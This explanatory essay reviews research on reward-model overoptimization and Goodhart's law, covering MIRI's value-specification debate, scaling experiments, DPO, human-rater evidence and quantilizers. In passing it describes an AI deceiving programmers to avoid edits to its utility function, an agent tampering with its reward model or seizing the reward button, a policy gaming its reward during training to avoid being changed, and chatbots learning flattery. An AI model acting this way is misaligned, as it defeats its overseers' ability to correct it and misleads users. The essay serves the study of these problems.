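Barnett's reading of the history fits poorly with passages in which MIRI's imagined machines understand people very well. In the 2016 talk he cites, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It discusses its plans with the programmers in English, works out that they would object to some of those plans, and acts reassuringly so that they won't edit its utility function. The function in Yudkowsky's article would also have to work on a physical description of everything, while GPT-4 judges a few sentences that someone has already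 written in human terms.

The replies make it hard to see why MIRI put so much weight on the complexity of value. If nobody can give a machine any chosen goal, simple values are nearly as hard to instill as complex ones, since even a goal that takes only 30 bits to specify has about one chance in a billion of turning up by luck. Yet Yudkowsky had used the complexity of value as a premise in arguing for the extra difficulty of building a friendly AI, and Soares, in a 2017 talk, treated learning the right objective and connecting it to the optimizer as separate pieces of critical work. Bensinger conceded some of this. He said that MIRI had used "value specification" for the part of the problem that would remain if we could reliably make a machine maximize something simple, such as diamonds, and had thought this part smallish but not trivial. He and Yudkowsky also hadn't expected AI to handle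 language as well as GPT-4 so early.

Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying values as a real difficulty, and that a system able to judge everyday outcomes decently arrived sooner than its members expected. This is a smaller advance than his phrase "human value function" suggests. MIRI worried about goals under heavy optimization, and good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence about the strange cases that a powerful optimizer would find. Barnett himself thought that optimizing a human-level specification to the extreme might cause "weird bugs", and that people would need better ways to supervise superintelligent systems.

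He nevertheless proposed using a future model's judgments as the reward for training an agent, and thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working for human-level AI. He assumed that developers could make the agent adopt the intended objective. In the same thread, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked which objective that was. An agent that wants high scores from the reward model has a reason to tamper with it. Making the agent want whatever the reward model would score highly when working normally removes that reason, but the agent would still want to produce a harmful piece of text if it came across one that happened to get an extremely high score. Only an agent that wants good outcomes would avoid both failures, and Kokotajlo thought that training one was basically the whole alignment problem.

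### Restatements since 2024

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about the complexity of human values and was never about what an AI could understand. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise. He argued that if we had a reliable function for human values, we would only have to make an AI care about that function, which is much easier to point to than everything people value. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, he said, an AI that experiments will discover that it can drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than doing it and they could use other AI tools.

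A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording and put less emphasis on what MIRI had said. He wrote that around 2015, many people in online discussions of AI safety expected a general AI to follow its stated goal rigidly and ignore what its makers meant. He considered this worry misguided for language models, since they usually do what users intend. This version of his argument is easier to defend, but it doesn't address what happens when training strongly optimizes a learned score.

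Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, centers on what AI systems come to care about. They argue that training doesn't let developers control what a system will want, just as evolution selected people for reproducing but produced people who use contraception. MIRI had made the same comparison in a research agenda years earlier, which supports its claim to have worried about motivation all along. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticized the book, and Bensinger defended it. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agrees with MacAskill that the comparison is informative but of limited value, because developers, unlike evolution, can choose their training with a goal in mind.

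The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether a safe AI needs human values. It argues that what matters most is whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, much as an honest person doesn't calculate the long-term effects before refusing to steal. Such an AI wouldn't have to want the same future we do, and its motives could be quite unlike a human's, as long as it behaved safely on every dangerous input it actually met. Developers would then not need a complete utility function, learned or written, but they would need training that reliably produces this refusal. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't answer all the standard objections to relying on such motives.

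## Does optimizing harder against a learned reward model make results worse?

In most experiments it does, once the optimization goes far enough. In this pattern, called overoptimization, the outputs improve at first and then get worse, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of it in 2022, and most later measurements copy their design, in which a large reward model replaces the human judges.

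### A model in place of human judges

To trace the rise and fall, researchers need to measure the quality of a policy's outputs at many points during optimization. Neighboring points differ only slightly, so people would have to make a great many comparisons at each one. Gao and colleagues instead treated the score from InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold reward", as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the higher-scoring answer, and set aside a tenth of the labels for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and checked the results against the gold reward.

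*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why it makes sense for the judge to be larger than the proxies. A reward model generally can't represent human judgment exactly, and a small network that imitates a large one generally can't match it exactly either.

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted their results:

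best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The number α measures how much early optimization helps, and β measures how strongly further optimization reduces that benefit. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which is also called β.) Both come from fitting the data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models.

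The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data well and did not derive them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula when they had only seen results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

An invented example shows how the best-of-n formula behaves. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

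| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence: log n − (n−1)/n | d | Gold reward: d(1 − 0.25d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). In this example, the gold reward therefore peaks at d = 2, where it equals α²/(4β), or 1. Drawing 16 samples per question gives 90% of that maximum. Drawing 60,000, almost 4,000 times as many, gives worse answers on average. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, twice the distance of the peak, which would take about 24 million samples per question to reach.

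For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Relative to the peak distance, the decline is more gradual than with best-of-n.

An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so drawing more samples can't make the results worse. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors are concentrated among the outputs it scores highly. Gao and colleagues considered four kinds of Goodhart effect and attributed most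 of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood optimization better. β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fit every size. A developer could therefore use a few small reward models to estimate how high the gold reward would get with a larger one.

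More data also helped, but only above a threshold. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, regardless of model size. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

Policy size mattered much less than Gao and colleagues had expected, even though one might think a more capable policy would find a reward model's weak spots sooner. When they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain from optimization.

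This is mildly reassuring, but it is based on two policies, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues note that neither was capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", adding a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. This is awkward for standard practice, since developers add the penalty partly to prevent overoptimization. Policies that had moved equally far from the starting policy earned the same gold reward with or without the penalty, but the penalty raised their proxy reward, so the proxy exaggerated their quality more. A penalty can still be useful if it stops training near the peak in gold reward, but a developer who doesn't know where the peak is won't know how strong to make the penalty. The researchers cautioned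 that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and for the same damage. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and some of those changes may not affect either reward. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

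Best-of-n and RLHF may call for different reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

Developers can also replace the reward model partway through, as InstructGPT's designers had already described. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would raise a policy's final gold reward by βd log k if α and β stayed the same across stages. Going from one reward model to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four only 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated refitting, again with a model as the judge. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements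 began to level off after three rounds, as one would expect if the benefit grows with the logarithm of k.

### How far can the gold reward be trusted?

The main limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge is that their experiment leaves out the difference between the gold labels and what people want. Those labels come from a model that makes errors, and the experiment treats its errors as correct.

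In one of their examples, a policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small proxy reward model scored the answers. Out of ten answers, the highest-scoring was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, which is overoptimization on a single question. But out of 30,000, it was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, which makes it a better answer than the sponge by the experiment's standard.

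The judge also learned from human raters, who can be misled, so real quality could start falling earlier than the gold reward indicates. The proxies and the judge were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. Gao and colleagues say their results might not carry over to real settings for this reason. They saw similar-looking curves on data from WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with a web browser, but using a second set of questions doesn't remove the problem with the judge.

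### The same curve without a separate reward model

Since Gao's experiment, many developers have adopted methods that skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. DPO solves this formula for the reward r, which is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. Developers can then put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on people's comparisons, using the policy as its own reward model.

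In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined whether overoptimization still occurs when there is no separate reward network to exploit. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. Their gold reward was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

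All three methods produced the familiar pattern, with win rates rising and then falling as the policies moved farther from the starting point. With weak penalties, policies often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is consistent with Gao's finding that policy size hardly mattered, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model, and larger reward models held up better in Gao's experiment too.

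Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to their win rates and got about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about equally well, and it has the same form as Gao's formula for best-of-n. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the general pattern, in which win rates rise and then fall, than for either exact formula.

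They also tested whether answer length explained the decline, since models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Their small example shows another way these methods can go wrong. The data contains one comparison in which a rater preferred answer A to answer B, another in which a rater preferred B to A, and none involving answer C. The training objective is satisfied as long as A and B are equally favored. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does a policy that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so probability can end up on answers that no one has judged in many ways. In a toy version of the problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto such answers.

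These experiments again used a model as the judge, and the largest policy had 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

### Why extra preference data buys so little

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find as tidy a formula for data as they had for the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

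√min(log M, K)

The gain thus depends on the smaller of log M and K. Letting the policy move farther from where it started doesn't help if there is too little data, nor does adding data if the policy has to stay close.

The argument behind the formula treats each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve of true quality, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best guess for any other answer is that its quality is average. Developers can therefore do no better than pick the best of the answers they have evidence about. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. With σ = 1, this limit is 3.7 for a thousand draws and only 5.3 for a million, because excellent answers are so rare.

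A similar argument applies to K. A policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K), because it can shift only so much probability toward rare answers. This matches the early part of Gao's best-of-n curve, where the gold reward rises roughly in proportion to d. The full bound also takes into account that only a fraction p of the answers in the data are relevant to any given prompt:

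gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order, even with noisy labels. Their bound describes the best possible use of the data, so it shows only where the gain must level off, not how far results will fall if developers keep optimizing against a flawed reward model.

The researchers used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each of up to 1,000 prompts. They tested each proxy by having it choose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

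With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. When noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%. One smooth curve covers the whole range from 600 comparisons up, so the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found may have been particular to their models.

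On such a curve, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Getting the same improvement again would require raising it to 4.57, which takes about 1.2 billion comparisons. At a dollar per comparison, the first improvement costs about $300,000 and the second more than $1 billion.

The formula also suggests how hard to optimize. K should rise by roughly as much as log M, so doubling the data justifies raising K by about 0.7 nats. With best-of-n sampling, that means drawing about twice as many answers.

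Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work. They either selected from answers that a fixed policy had written or calculated how an ideal trained policy would weight those answers. The theory also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The real scores were somewhat lopsided, but the formula still fit.

### Evidence from people

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect with human raters in 2020, before Gao built a synthetic version of it. They trained summarization policies with a range of KL penalties and asked raters to compare the summaries. Moderate optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. This is direct evidence that overoptimization can make results worse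 in people's judgment, and isn't just a disagreement between two networks.

*WebGPT* (2021) reports that, for OpenAI's browsing system, a second reward model trained on separate data predicted people's preferences well for best-of-n sampling with n up to 64. At n = 64, the KL divergence from the original model is 3.2 nats. The developers expected the predictions to become too optimistic at larger n, where the second model's own errors would begin to matter.

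Later researchers have seldom gone back to human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic judges, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Its own more realistic test used GPT-4o to imitate human raters.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human judgments without training a policy or collecting new ratings. They took collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' ratings as the gold reward. They then gave more weight to the items with high proxy ratings and calculated how much the gold reward improved.

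Their formula for the gain is A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. In terms of d, this is Ad + Bd², the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. Including the B term reduced the prediction error at the largest distance they tested by 8% to 44%, depending on the dataset. But that distance was only 0.10 nats, and best-of-n reaches 0.19 nats with two samples. In a quarter to a half of the splits, the uncertainty range for B also included zero. The ratings therefore support the formula for very gentle optimization but don't show whether or when human judgments start to fall.

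Companies that optimize chatbots on users' reactions can collect much more human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "love" reaction on a message. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this score no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The chatbot received more love reactions as the weight increased. But when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the version trained with heavy weight had started to end conversations unnecessarily.

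In this experiment, love reactions were both the training target and the measure of success, and they kept rising, so the experiment doesn't show the gold reward falling. The damage was in something the reactions didn't measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another chatbot with real users, suggests how this could happen. Its users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodbyes are common, and often didn't give one when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. Training on those reactions would reward a policy for flattering people, saying goodbye and avoiding clarifying questions.

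The developers of that chatbot concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They now use these models only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers. They also keep the win rate measured by their reward models below 70%, because they consider a higher rate a sign of overoptimization.

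## Why does the score come apart from what was wanted?

A search for high scores finds good answers, but it also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Ordinary noise in the scores makes a policy look better than it is without making it worse, so noise doesn't explain the declines in actual quality that experimenters have measured. The usual cause is a kind of answer that scores much too high and that the policy rarely gives until optimization makes it common. Most of the theorems about this problem apply equally to hand-written utility functions and learned reward models.

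### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort Goodhart effects by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

A regressional Goodhart effect comes from noise. Contractors sometimes click carelessly when rating answers, so a reward model scores some answers a little too high and others a little too low. The top-scoring answer out of 100 is probably good, but its score is probably too high.

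In the extremal kind, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between the score and what was wanted no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns that length is good, and the policy keeps adding text after it has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses basketball as an example. Height helps players, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

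Causal Goodhart effects occur when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model has learned to reward length. A policy can then make its answers longer without making them more informative. This can happen even at ordinary lengths, because length itself didn't make the answers good. Manheim and Garrabrant also put a teacher who alters students' grades in this category, so the category includes some tampering.

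The adversarial kind requires a second agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A policy with its own goals could similarly work out what a reward model favors and produce it during training to avoid being changed.

The right response depends on why the score diverges from what was wanted. In his post, Garrabrant recommends still choosing the highest-scoring option if noise is the only problem, and stopping short of the highest scores if the danger is that the proxy fails at extreme values. He also suggests keeping the proxy secret from adversaries, but doubts that this would work against a superintelligent one.

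### How much can noise explain?

Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves. If we learn an answer's score, our best estimate of its quality is:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 1/3, the last factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. An answer that scores 4 above average is therefore likely to be 3 above average in quality, and one that scores 8 above average is likely to be 6 above. The score overstates quality by more as optimization continues. But the factor is always positive, so with this kind of noise a higher score always predicts higher quality, although some of the optimization can be wasted.

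Gao and colleagues concluded the same about their own curves. Since the gold reward eventually fell, either the errors didn't meet these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work, which they thought was mostly the extremal kind. They also interpreted part of their formula as a measure of noise. This part is the gap between how fast the proxy reward rises and how fast the gold reward would rise without the term that bends its curve downward. According to the formula, refitting the reward model during training reduces the bend but doesn't change this gap.

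### A rare answer that wins

A very small example is enough to produce the rise and fall. In an appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes a policy that can give three answers to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each, and users would find them acceptable 90% and 60% of the time. The third has a probability of 2% and is acceptable 40% of the time, but it has a feature that the reward model scores too highly. The three answers' proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer narrowly scores highest.

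The formula for the ideal RLHF policy, with its factor of e^(r/β), gives these results at several strengths β of the KL penalty:

| Penalty β | Share of the worst answer | Proxy reward | True quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
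| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | 3.90 |

Gentle optimization mostly removes the mediocre answer, whose proxy reward is far below the others, and this raises quality to about 0.86. After that, the proxy reward can increase only if optimization favors the worst answer, whose proxy reward is 0.02 higher than the best answer's. Stronger optimization therefore lowers quality, which falls below its starting level when β is less than about 0.0083, while the proxy reward continues to rise.

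Before optimization, this reward model looks very good. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, and it correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, far more than real reward models do on human comparisons. It gets the other 8% wrong because they all include the rare answer.

Low training error therefore doesn't ensure low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues have studied this gap for learned rewards. If an answer appears with probability p in the training data, an error of size e in its score adds only p × e to the average error. As p shrinks, this contribution approaches zero, but if the error makes that answer score highest, a policy that fully optimizes the proxy still gives it every time. In Gans's example, the regret is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and it would still be 0.5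 if the bad answer's probability in the training data were one in a million.

This difficulty is specific to learned rewards, because a hand-written function has no training error that people could find reassuring. The closest equivalent is a programmer testing the function on typical cases and finding nothing wrong.

### When can one reward safely replace another?

We might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost impossible if we take "never" literally. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

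J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because whenever it ranks one list above another, the higher-ranked list is at least as good for the owner.

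But the same proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy scores the first policy 1 and the second 0.5, but the owner would prefer the second, scoring them 1 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that most pairs of rewards are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Their result covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that the allowed policies include every one that chooses actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same way or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The proof treats a policy's expected reward as a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how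 often the policy takes that action there. The small changes to these weights that leave the sum unchanged form a flat surface. If the two rewards have different surfaces, some small change to the policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

Restricting the policies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones doesn't help. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a safe, nontrivial proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

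The theorem applies regardless of where either reward came from. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before deployment. They conclude the same about a hand-written reward for a narrow task, if we treat it as a proxy for everything its author cares about.

Hackability is a weaker warning than it may seem, because a reward model counts as hackable even if it only misranks two nearly identical policies by a tiny amount or undervalues a policy no training run would ever find. The researchers give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if its reward would fail to credit that. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward doesn't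 have to lead to hacking. To predict how much quality a policy will lose, we need to know more about the reward model's errors.

### What happens to features the proxy leaves out?

One common error is to leave something out of the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several attributes, all of which a person wants more of, but the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

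One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the attributes can't fall below zero, and revenue and engagement start at 1 each while the other two start at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, utility at first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10, but it can rise to a maximum of about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two have dropped to zero. Utility is then also about 14.1, less than at the start.

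Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of it and gain some of what the proxy counts. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every number u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set, so endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for an endless fall in another. If this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it counts will eventually drive utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without such a guaranteed loss.

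The proof allows the proxy to be learned rather than written by a person. A reward model can omit attributes that raters can't see, such as whether a cited source exists, just as a person writing a utility function omits attributes they forget. The proof also assumes that attributes compete, which is less certain for language models. A careful answer may be both more accurate and more polite than a careless one, in which case a policy can improve on both even if the reward model detects only politeness. The theorem applies once no such joint improvements remain.

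Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that a person can get better results by updating the proxy as the world changes. In the example, someone could notice that diversity is declining when the values are 5, 5, 5 and 5, and add it to the proxy. Refitting a reward model on a policy's latest outputs can serve the same purpose if the raters can see what is missing.

### Why can large errors defeat a KL penalty?

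A KL penalty discourages rare answers, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If a policy comes to always give an answer that it used to give once in a million times, its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. With a penalty of β per nat, this change raises the objective if the answer's score is more than 13.8β above the average under the starting policy. For a one-in-a-billion answer the threshold is 20.7β, only 50% higher. The penalty's effectiveness therefore depends on whether the largest errors in the score grow faster than this threshold as answers get rarer.

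El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimization depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer, which is the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and the harmful outcome is more likely when errors have a long tail.

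A policy can exploit long-tailed errors in a reward model despite a KL penalty. Suppose errors are independent of quality, and an error greater than t occurs with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then affect one answer in a billion. If the policy changes so that 1% of its answers come from that group and the other 99% stay as they were, the KL divergence is at most 0.01 × 20.7, or about 0.21 nats, but the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. If the policy instead takes 0.1% of its answers from those with errors above a million, the divergence is at most about 0.04 nats and the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 or more. True quality doesn't change in either case, because the errors are independent of it. The penalized score can therefore grow without limit while the answers get no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) argues against relying on a KL penalty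 when errors are heavy-tailed.

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that moves 0.21 nats from its starting point can raise its average score by at most √(2 × 0.21), or about 0.65. Extreme errors are then too rare to be worth the penalty for seeking them out.

The reward models that Gao and colleagues measured don't seem to have had heavy-tailed errors among the sampled answers. With the 1/t³ errors, the best proxy score out of n would grow roughly with the cube root of n, making it about eight times as high at n = 60,000 as at n = 100. The measured proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, which less than doubles over that range. But 60,000 samples can't rule out a much rarer error, and reinforcement learning may find answers that nobody would get by sampling from the starting policy.

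Hand-written rewards can have the same problem. If a bug in a video game lets a player collect unlimited points, a KL penalty may be too weak to keep a policy away from the bug.

### What does limited optimization buy?

If rare answers cause the problem, one remedy is to limit how common they can become. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the underlying idea, which is that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart effects and optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a method called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the one with the highest score.

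A quantilizer built on a language model would sample from the top fraction q of the starting policy's answers, ranked by proxy score. This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% gives one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the proxy ranks the disastrous answer highest, and whether a person or a network produced the scores.

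Best-of-n sampling limits the risk of disaster in much the same way as a quantilizer. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the chance that any of 100 draws is disastrous is at most one in 10,000. But best-of-n picks the highest-scoring draw in its sample, while a quantilizer chooses among outputs above its cutoff without regard to their scores.

In Gans's example, a quantilizer that samples from the top half of answers gives the worst answer 4% of the time and reaches a quality of 0.88, slightly better than the best value in the table. When it samples from the top 2%, it always gives the worst answer. Best-of-4 reaches a quality of 0.84, but best-of-100 falls to 0.47. Both methods work well with the right setting, but you can't tell from the proxy score which setting that is. They also protect only against harms that the starting policy rarely causes.

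Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have studied proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a correlation, ρ, gives a guarantee if we measure the policy's movement by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To compute this, we take the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the starting policy's answers. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the starting policy,

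true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)

The true reward is the sum of a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The predicted part rises by ρ for each unit of proxy gain. The remainder can fall, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its fall to its standard deviation, √(1 − ρ²), times the square root of the χ² divergence.

Even when the correlation is good, quality can fall a lot once the policy has moved far enough. In Gans's example, the correlation ρ is 0.88. When β is 0.035, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.80 on quality, and the actual quality is 0.86. When β is 0.005, the bound is only 0.54, and the actual quality is 0.555.

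The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare answers than the KL divergence. The policy that took 1% of its answers from a one-in-a-billion group had a KL divergence of at most 0.21 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. A penalty based on χ² would therefore discourage that exploit far more strongly.

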